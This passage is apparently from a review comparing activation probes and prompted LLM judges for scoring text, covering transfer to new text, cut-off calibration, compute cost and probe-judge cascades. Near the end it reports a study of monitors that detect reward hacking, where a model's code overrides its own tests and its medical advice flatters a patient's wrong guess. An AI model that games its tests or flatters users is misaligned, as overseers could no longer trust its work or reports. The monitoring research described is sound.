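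Results so far are mixed. Maiya and colleagues' unsupervised probes carried over well between six datasets, while Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes mostly did worse than the judge on benchmarks they weren't trained on. But many of those datasets differed in the concept being scored as well as in the texts. Essay scoring is a cleaner test because the concept can stay the same while the topic changes.

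### Essays on a new question

In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained ridge regression probes on American students' essays on seven of eight questions, tested them on essays on the remaining question, and repeated this for every question. The essays came from the ASAP dataset and its extension, ASAP++. People had graded them overall and for traits such as organisation and word choice.

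Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement with the human grades and penalises each error by the square of its size, so an error of three grades counts nine times as much as an error of one. Across six language models, the average kappa ranged from 0.62 for Qwen3-0.6B to 0.65 for Qwen3-8B. The best of six earlier scorers, all designed for unseen questions, reached 0.60.

The probes' figures are too high, because Chi and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head and reported whichever did best on the test essays. Llama-2-7B alone has 1,024 heads. They acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show that probes beat the earlier scorers. They also didn't prompt the six models for grades, so a prompted judge might have done better than the probes. Still, a lucky choice of head is unlikely to produce a kappa of 0.65, so some of what the probes learned must apply to more than one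 question.

Simple probes carried over better than complex ones. On Qwen3-8B, linear probes averaged 0.65 and small neural networks averaged 0.55. More training data didn't always help. Leaving the essays on question 7 out of training raised agreement on question 8 by 6% on average, and by 23% for the trait "conventions".

In *From Texts to Scores*, Zuo, You and colleagues (2026) studied eight models on two English datasets, ASAP++ and CSEE, and on Portuguese essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. They found that linear probes could predict essay quality and partially carried over to new questions, even where the grading rubrics differed.

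### Essays from a new source

The eight ASAP questions differ in topic but share much else, including the writers' country and age group. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) ran a harder test on nine collections of essays by language learners, in seven languages, with proficiency levels on the European CEFR scale. They trained probes on seven embedding models, using either a mixture of all nine collections or eight of them, with the ninth held out for testing.

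The probes' average kappa was 0.59 on new essays from the training mixture and 0.38 on an unseen collection. A simple model that used only essay length, sentence length and word length fell from 0.45 to 0.34, so the probes' lead over it shrank from 0.14 to 0.04.

The drop may occur because a probe could guess an essay's level fairly well by recognising its collection, without assessing the writing. Of the 806 Italian essays, 96% were at the second or third level, and in one of the English collections, only one essay in 488 was below the third. Recognising the collection doesn't help on a new one, where the probe has to tell one essay from another. Part of the drop may also come from the measure, since kappa on the mixture is higher for a scorer that can tell the collections apart.

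If the company trained a probe on outage reports from its phone app and feature requests from its website, the probe could likewise learn to detect text from the app instead of reports of outages.

### Adding a question before reading the hidden state

One way to make a probe less dependent on its training texts is to add a question about the concept after each text. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested this on a version of GPT-4o. They work at OpenAI, so they could read hidden states that outsiders can't. For each concept, they compared three scorers:

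- The plain probe reads the last token of the text alone.
- The prompted probe reads the last token after a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?"
- The model's own answer is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" after the question, and needs no labels.

The concepts were harassment, violence, the sentiment of film reviews and the correctness of GPT-4o's answers to obscure factual questions. The prompted probe did better than the plain one, especially when there were few labels. The model's own answer also did well, but either probe could beat it with enough labels. On factual correctness, both probes were much better than the model's own answer.

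Tillman and Mossing then trained the probes for harassment and violence on English text and tested them on other languages. They ran a similar test between single messages and longer conversations. Among probes that did equally well on familiar text, the prompted ones did at least as well as the plain ones on unfamiliar text in all four cases. But Tillman and Mossing call the evidence somewhat mixed, and the test sets were small. The harassment set had only 149 positive examples before they split it by language or format.

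The improvement likely occurs because a model's hidden states are used to predict the next token. At the end of "Our shop is down and nobody can pay.", the next token could begin another sentence or a greeting, so the last hidden state need not contain much about urgency. If the text continues with "Is this message urgent? Answer Yes or No.", the hidden state at the final token has to contain information about urgency for the model to predict the answer, and the probe reads that hidden state. The question is also the same after every email and chat message, which may make their hidden states more alike.

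Chi and colleagues' essay probes support this explanation. The researchers normally gave the model the essay question, the essay and an instruction to evaluate a particular trait, and then removed parts of this input:

| Input to Llama-2-7B | Average kappa on unseen questions |
|---|---|
| Essay question, essay and instruction | 0.65 |
| Essay and instruction | 0.58 |
| Essay question and essay | 0.54 |
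| Essay alone | 0.53 |

The instruction mattered more than the essay question did, although a reader needs the essay question to judge whether an essay answers it.

Including an instruction in the input doesn't guarantee that a probe will carry over. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's input also began with an instruction to assess the CEFR level, and their probes still failed on new collections. But they used embedding models, which developers train to represent text rather than to answer questions about it.

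Tillman and Mossing's comparison probably understates how well the judge can do, because they put little effort into wording the questions and didn't let the model reason before answering. Adding labelled examples to the prompt didn't help, and tended to make the answers worse on harassment and violence. Adding the model's own answer to the prompted probe's score didn't substantially improve on the better of the two.

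### Which changes matter most

"New text" can mean a new topic, style, length, language or author, and most tests change several of these at once. Mishra and colleagues separated three kinds of change in their probes for the correctness of medical answers. They trained the probes on textbook prose from one exam collection and measured the average loss in AUC over four models:

| What changed | Loss in AUC |
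|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam collection (MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
| Exam collection (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

A new topic within medicine reduced performance only slightly. Training on all four writing styles recovered 0.06 of the AUC on the three non-textbook styles and lowered the AUC on textbook prose by at most 0.03. A company that expects both emails and chats should label some of each for training.

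The large loss on MedMCQA is harder to explain. The researchers rewrote 100 of its questions in the format of the training collection and left the answers unchanged, but the AUC stayed at 0.56. By elimination, they suspect the cause is how the exam writers wrote the wrong answers. A probe may learn to recognize the kinds of mistakes in one collection and miss other kinds.

*A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* tested whether probes for difficulty carry over between languages, using the same maths problems in 21 languages. Probes that read late layers were the most accurate within one language, but probes that read early layers carried over better to other languages. A company that chooses its layer using only English messages could therefore pick a poor one for messages in other languages.

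The evidence on text length is only indirect, because neither study described here trained a probe on texts of one length and tested it on texts of another. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, trained separate probes on 25 models for three writing tasks. On average, the best layer's probe explained 43% of the variance in human scores for answers of about 47 words, 63% for emails of about 117 words and 77% for essays of about 214 words. The probes may have done better on longer texts because those gave the models more to judge, but the task with the shortest texts also had the fewest examples and a coarser grading scale. Zuo and colleagues found that the neurons most closely related to essay scores tended to lie in deeper layers for longer essays, so a probe on a layer that suits short messages might do worse on long ones.

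The effect of changing who wrote the text is even less clear. Some probes trained on model-written conversations have worked on human-written ones, but no study in this section changed only the author. This matters to a company that has few real messages and trains on invented ones instead.

Probes also carry over less well when they have to grade more finely. The probes that Li and colleagues trained to predict DeepSeek's grades carried over poorly between maths datasets even when they only had to separate "high" from "low". With all five grades, F1 fell to between about 10 and 25%, roughly the level of guessing, and transfer from the harder dataset to the easier one was worse than the reverse.

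### When the ranking survives but the cut-off fails

Some of these failures are easy to repair. Suppose that every chat message's hidden state differs from that of a comparable email by the same vector δ, perhaps because chats are less formal. The probe's score for a chat message is then

w · (h + δ) + b = (w · h + b) + w · δ

The last term is the same for every chat message, so it can't change their order. But it moves all of them relative to the cut-off. In this example, w · δ is −2.5 and the company flags every score above 0:

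| Message | Score as an email | Score as a chat message |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can pay | 3 | 0.5 |
| Two colleagues cannot log in | 2 | −0.5 |
| The invoice is wrong and due today | 1 | −1.5 |
| How do I change my address? | −1 | −3.5 |
| The logo looks blurry | −2 | −4.5 |
| A dark mode would be nice | −3 | −5.5 |

In both columns, all three urgent messages score above the other three, so the AUC is 1. But the probe flags all three urgent emails and only one of the three urgent chat messages.

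The company could try to fix this without labels by adding 2.5 to every chat score, so that the average chat message scores 0, as the average email does. That works here because half the messages in each channel are urgent. Suppose that in a quiet week the chat scores are −0.5, −3.5, −3.5, −4.5, −4.5 and −5.5, and only the first message is urgent. The average is −3.67, so the company would add 3.67 to every score. Both scores of −3.5 would rise to 0.17, causing two false alarms. Using a few dozen labelled chat messages to choose the shift is safer.

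Cut-offs do shift this much in practice. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts on datasets left out of training. The best overall cut-off was 0.01, and using it instead of 0.5 raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.85. Mishra and colleagues' best cut-offs also differed greatly between writing styles. Recalibrating the probes on labelled answers in the same style reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.34 to 0.14.

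Changing the cut-off cannot fix a probe that ranks new text in the wrong order. In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), some probes used a single number that summarised how much a model's layers differed. When trained on different datasets, these probes sometimes ranked the same test items in nearly opposite orders. The same could happen to the company if urgent emails tend to be long and urgent chat messages short, because a probe that relies on length would then rank the chats in the wrong order. The company should therefore check the AUC on labelled chats before it adjusts the cut-off.

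### The probe against the same model's own answer

A probe that loses accuracy on new text may still be better than the judge. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models solve problems from the maths datasets GSM8K and MATH, then judge whether their own answers were correct. They compared the yes-probability with a probe on the same judging prompt. The probe was a group of small neural networks that used 32 attention heads, so a linear probe might behave differently. The table shows AUC.

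| Model | Tested on | Yes-probability | Probe from the other dataset | Probe from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The probe beat the yes-probability in five of six cases when it was trained on the dataset it was tested on. When it was trained on the other dataset, it lost in five of six, and the exception was Llama on GSM8K, where the yes-probability was weak.

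When the researchers switched to MATH, they also ran the models at a lower numerical precision and allowed longer answers, so they can't say how much each change contributed. Whatever the cause, they recommend the yes-probability when there is no labelled data from the new setting.

Removing surface features from the probe's inputs made it perform worse on MATH. The researchers used a regression, as Mukherjee and Sitaram did, but fitted it on GSM8K. If an input rises by 0.2 for every 100 words in the training data but by only 0.05 in the new data, the correction for a text with 300 extra words subtracts 0.6 instead of 0.15, which leaves the input 0.45 too low. The corrected Llama probe had an AUC of 0.45 on MATH, which is worse than guessing.

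A detector that used only seven surface features, such as the number of words and digits, scored at most 0.03 lower when it moved between datasets. On MATH, it beat Llama's transferred probe (0.77 against 0.60). However, it did worse than the yes-probability in four of the six cases.

Mishra and colleagues also found that changing the writing style lowered the yes-probability's AUC less than the probe's, by 0.06 on average compared with about 0.10. On the two larger models, the yes-probability was about as accurate as the probe across all four styles.

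### A judge can also depend on one kind of text

A judge's prompt can carry over poorly if it was written or tuned for a particular group of texts. In *A Hybrid Approach to Zero-Shot Cross-Corpus Essay Scoring* (Chikake and Mihailov, 2026), judges with no task-specific training graded essays significantly better with a rubric that matched the group of writers than with one for another group. Simple linguistic features carried over more reliably than either kind of rubric. The company's emails may come from administrators who describe a fault precisely, while its chats come from shop staff who write "its not working again". A judge using a rubric that defines a 5 as "names the affected system" would then underrate the chats.

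Training a judge adds to the risk that it will score unfamiliar text poorly. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested fine-tuned judges on new answers to questions from their training data and on answers to new questions. Nearly all of them did worse on the new questions. Any scorer that learns from examples, not just a probe on hidden states, can learn patterns that hold only for those examples.

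The drop in performance on unfamiliar text varies. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) tested an open model on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The essays answered eight questions, and the model had been trained on essays about two others. Kappa stayed between 0.68 and 0.73 and was no higher for questions closer to the training topics. This comparison can't reveal a loss that affected all eight questions equally, but it shows that a trained scorer can perform consistently across topics when the exam and grading scale stay the same.

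### Changing one thing at a time

Gulati and Wunder compared the relevant scorers but changed several conditions at once. Mishra and colleagues changed conditions separately, but they studied whether answers were correct, which isn't a matter of degree. A better experiment would compare the scorers Gulati and Wunder used, change one condition at a time, and test a graded concept such as urgency.

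The researchers would train on English billing emails. They would collect test sets that each differ from the training emails in one respect: emails about another product, chat messages, much longer emails, translations, and emails written by a language model. The same people would grade all of them for urgency, including the translations, because rewording a message can change how urgent it sounds.

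The researchers would use one open model to produce every score. They would compare a plain probe, a probe applied after a question, and the judge's expected rating when its prompt gives a general definition of urgency. They would also tune a second judging prompt on the same labels used to train the probes. They would fix the layer, prompts and cut-offs before looking at the new texts, and report the ranking and the cut-off errors separately.

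They would also train a fresh probe on each new kind of text, because some texts are harder to score. Suppose the email probe's correlation with human grades falls from 0.80 to 0.65 on chats. If a probe trained on chats also reaches only 0.65, the drop is due to the chats being harder to score. The tuned prompt would help explain any loss beyond that. If it lost as much as the probes did, the cause would be fitting a scorer to one kind of text, and a company would gain little by replacing its probe with a tuned judge. If only the probes lost accuracy, that would support the sceptics' view that the learned direction is less general than a written definition.

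## Cost, access to the model, and using the methods together

A probe costs almost nothing only when a language model has already processed the text for another reason. If the software company uses an open model to draft a reply to every customer message, that model computes the hidden states anyway, and an urgency probe can reuse them. If the company runs the model only to score messages, it also has to pay for that processing, and the probe costs about as much as a yes-probability.

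### Counting the operations

A model performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, for each token it reads or writes. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, or 8 trillion for a message of 500 tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same estimate. Its full formula also counts the operations that relate tokens to one another, but these add less than 1% for a message of this length.

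A last-token probe computes a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers, which takes about 8,000 operations. A judge that writes 300 tokens of reasoning needs another 4.8 trillion operations. The table applies these figures to three scorers that use the same model. The 30-token question about urgency comes after the message.

| Scorer | Operations if the model hasn't read the message | Operations if it has |
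|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 8.0 trillion | 8,000 |
| Yes-probability after the question | 8.5 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| Question, 300 tokens of reasoning, grade | 13.3 trillion | 5.3 trillion |

The last column applies only if the software kept the model's intermediate results from the first reading. If a different model is the judge, or the question comes before the message, the judge has to read everything again.

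A company that runs the model only for a probe can stop at the layer the probe uses, which saves about half of the 8 trillion operations if that layer is in the middle. Scoring a second concept, such as politeness, takes only another 8,000 operations. However, Tillman and Mossing's probes worked better after a question about the concept, and each new question would take half a trillion operations.

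Writing out reasoning also takes more time per token than reading a message, because a model can read all the tokens of a message at once but writes its reasoning one token at a time.

Whether the difference in cost matters depends on the number of messages. Rao and Callison-Burch paid about 6 cents for 5,003 judgements from Jev, and between roughly $2 and $20 for the same judgements from each of three language-model judges. Collecting labels for a probe would probably cost more than that. At the same prices, a million judgements a day would cost about $13 a day with Jev and $4,100 with the most expensive judge.

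### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested probes in the favourable situation, where a chatbot, here Llama-3.3-70B, has already processed the conversation. The concept was whether a conversation is high-stakes, meaning it could lead to significant harm.

GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples in four languages, and the researchers removed those that were ambiguous or could be classified from a few telltale words. They tested the probes on six existing datasets, five natural and one synthetic, including clinical notes and messages about mental health. GPT-4o also labelled these datasets. The researchers again dropped ambiguous cases, so the test was easier than scoring everything a company receives.

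An attention probe, the best probe on the development data, reached an average AUC of 0.916 on the test data, about as good as prompted or fine-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The probe needed about 16,000 additional operations per token, about a millionth of the 16 billion needed by an 8-billion-parameter judge. A classifier based on word statistics did far worse than the probe.

The prompted models' scores came from output probabilities, not written grades. With these scores, Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUC of 0.929 in one of the paper's comparisons and 0.970 in another, so the probe trailed it by between 0.01 and 0.05. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two figures are 0.877 and 0.916, and the probe's is 0.887, so the results don't settle whether the probe beat prompting on the smaller model.

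Single words could still mislead the attention probe. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". An urgency probe could similarly score "URGENT!!! Does the logo come in blue?" as urgent because of its first word.

### When false alarms are expensive

A scorer with a good AUC can still perform poorly at the cut-off a company needs. When McKenzie and colleagues set the cut-offs so that each scorer flagged 1% of the cases that were not high-stakes (a 1% false-positive rate), the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%.

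AUC barely reflects this difference because it is the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. The range up to 1% has only a hundredth of the weight in that average. If one scorer's recall were 12 percentage points higher than the other's throughout this range and equal elsewhere, its AUC would be only 0.0012 higher.

Suppose the company receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 100 are urgent. At a false-positive rate of 1%, either scorer would raise 99 false alarms. With the recall measured in the study, the probe would find 43 urgent messages and the language model 55, so most of either scorer's alarms would be false. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models they tested could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. The probes caught far more at false-positive rates of 20 to 40%, but rates that high are acceptable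 only if a flagged message just gets a second reading.

Google's report on probes for Gemini, by Kramár and colleagues, uses a weighted error as its main measure. For these cyberattack detectors, a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The table shows the weighted error and three of the rates used to calculate it.

| Scorer | Weighted error | False alarms on short ordinary prompts | Missed attacks over several turns | Missed attacks in very long inputs |
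|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 0.3% | 14% | 6% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 26% | 3% |
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 6.18% | 1.1% | 63% | 99% |

The selected probe performed almost as well as Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it missed almost twice as many attacks that developed over several turns. It is also nonlinear. It passes each hidden state through a small neural network, computes an attention-weighted average for every window of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average. The linear probe averaged over inputs of up to a million tokens, so a short harmful request barely changed the result. Customer messages are much shorter, so a linear probe should lose less accuracy on them.

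### Letting the probe choose what the judge reads

A company can combine the two methods by having a probe score every message and a judge check only those with uncertain scores. Suppose the judge is a 70-billion-parameter model that reads the 500-token message and the question, then writes 300 tokens. That takes 116 trillion operations per message. If no model has already read the messages, the company has to run one just for the probe. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 20% of the messages sent on to the judge, the average is 8 + 0.2 × 116 = 31 trillion operations per message, 73% fewer than using the judge on every message.

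Screening messages with a probe before the judge saves no computation if the probe is too weak. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, a first scorer that performs near chance sends 90 to 100% of cases on to the second. At 95%, the company in the example would use 118 trillion operations per message, slightly more than if it sent every message straight to the judge.

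McKenzie and colleagues ranked the conversations by probe score, sent those with the least certain scores (closest to the median) to a language model, and averaged the two scores. With most language models, this matched the model's own performance using a half to a third of the computation, or exceeded it using the same amount. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, sending only the 40% of conversations with the least certain probe scores worked as well as sending them all. With the strongest model, the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the combination saved computation but didn't raise the best AUC.

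The median works as a guide to uncertainty in these test sets because half of the cases are high-stakes. If only 1% of the company's messages are urgent, the messages in the middle of the ranking are nearly all routine, and running the judge on them would be wasteful. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend their selection rule for a deployed system.

Kramár and colleagues instead set two cut-offs on separate validation data. They accept the probe's classification when its score is below the lower cut-off or above the upper one, and send everything in between to Gemini. The selected probe combined with Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Flash, and rose when more did. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

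Both rules assume that an uncertain case is one the judge can improve. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, trained a second probe to predict the improvement itself:

Benefit = judge's probability for the correct label − probe's probability for the correct label

If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 and the judge gives it 0.9, the benefit is 0.5. If the judge gives it 0.3, the benefit is −0.1, and the company should keep the probe's score even though the probe is unsure.

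In one of their cases, the first probe correctly rated a routine wrist radiology report as low-stakes, but an uncertainty rule sent the report to the judge, which rated it high-stakes with near certainty. The second probe would have kept the correct score.

Pona and colleagues used four of McKenzie's datasets and let the judge, Gemma-3-27B, read up to 35% of the cases. Choosing cases by predicted benefit gave an AUC 4.0 points higher (on a 100-point scale) than choosing them by uncertainty. When they tried a judge that was worse than the probe, replacing the probe's scores with the judge's on a fixed share of cases eventually made the results worse than the probe's alone. The benefit rule sent only about 35% of cases to the judge, even when it could have sent 80%. However, the second probe needs extra training data, in this case 1,380 labelled cases that the judge had also scored.

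A judge can correct a cheap scorer only where the two make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch used Jev, or a similar model called Decider, as the first step and a language-model judge as the second. With the cheaper judges, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single scorer, even when they chose the cut-offs on the test data. On most datasets, though, the combination matched the best language-model judge for less than half its cost.

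Neither Jev nor Decider is a probe on another model's hidden states. A probe trained on the company's own labels may make mistakes that differ more from the judge's. The company can check this by counting how often the judge is right on the labelled messages the probe gets wrong.

### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the model | Labels | If the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written grade | Text output | Only for checking | Check the grades again |
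| Output probability | Probabilities of the possible answers | For checking and for setting a cut-off | Check again and reset the cut-off |
| Linear probe | Hidden states | For training, setting a cut-off and checking | Choose a layer and train again |

Probes require hidden states, so most companies can run them only on models with open weights. Google can run probes on Gemini because it owns the model, and the findings of Kramár and colleagues informed the probes it now uses in its products. Jev and Decider are an intermediate option because customers can get their probabilities through a commercial service, and Decider's weights are also open.

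Labels from the company's own messages may matter more than access to hidden states. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared probes and a judge on three kinds of bad answers from a small Qwen model. The probes used that model's hidden states, and the judge was the far larger Qwen3-235B. The table shows AUC.

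| Fault in the answer | Probe trained on the same task | Probe trained on other data | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that overrides its own tests | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Medical advice that agrees with a patient's wrong guess | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Biographies with invented facts | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The probes scored about the same as the judge without labels from the task, and 0.16 to 0.26 higher with them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge, because its prompt described cheating in general and didn't name the particular fault. A stronger judge, Kimi K2.5, also did better, reaching 0.91 on the code. The biography results for the judge and the same-task probe come from only 93 answers.

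A few labeled examples from the setting where a probe will be used can improve it a good deal. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on examples invented by GPT-4o, then trained them further on cases from the datasets where they would be used. As few as 32 such cases improved the average AUC, and with more, the probes overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The language models didn't get the same cases. Still, the result suggests that a company could start cheaply by training a probe on invented messages and adding real ones as its staff label them.

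A probe's weights fit only the model whose hidden states it was trained on. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in each hidden state and Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192, so a probe for one can't run on the other. Even when two models have hidden states of the same size, the numbers may stand for different things. The company should therefore keep the labelled messages so it can train a new probe if it changes models. It would run the messages through the new model once and fit new weights, which for 500 messages takes about as much computation as scoring 500 messages.

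A hosted judge needs no retraining, but it can change without notice. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that most of the services they used may later return different verdicts under the same model name. With an open model, the company decides when to switch versions and can first test the new one on its labelled messages.
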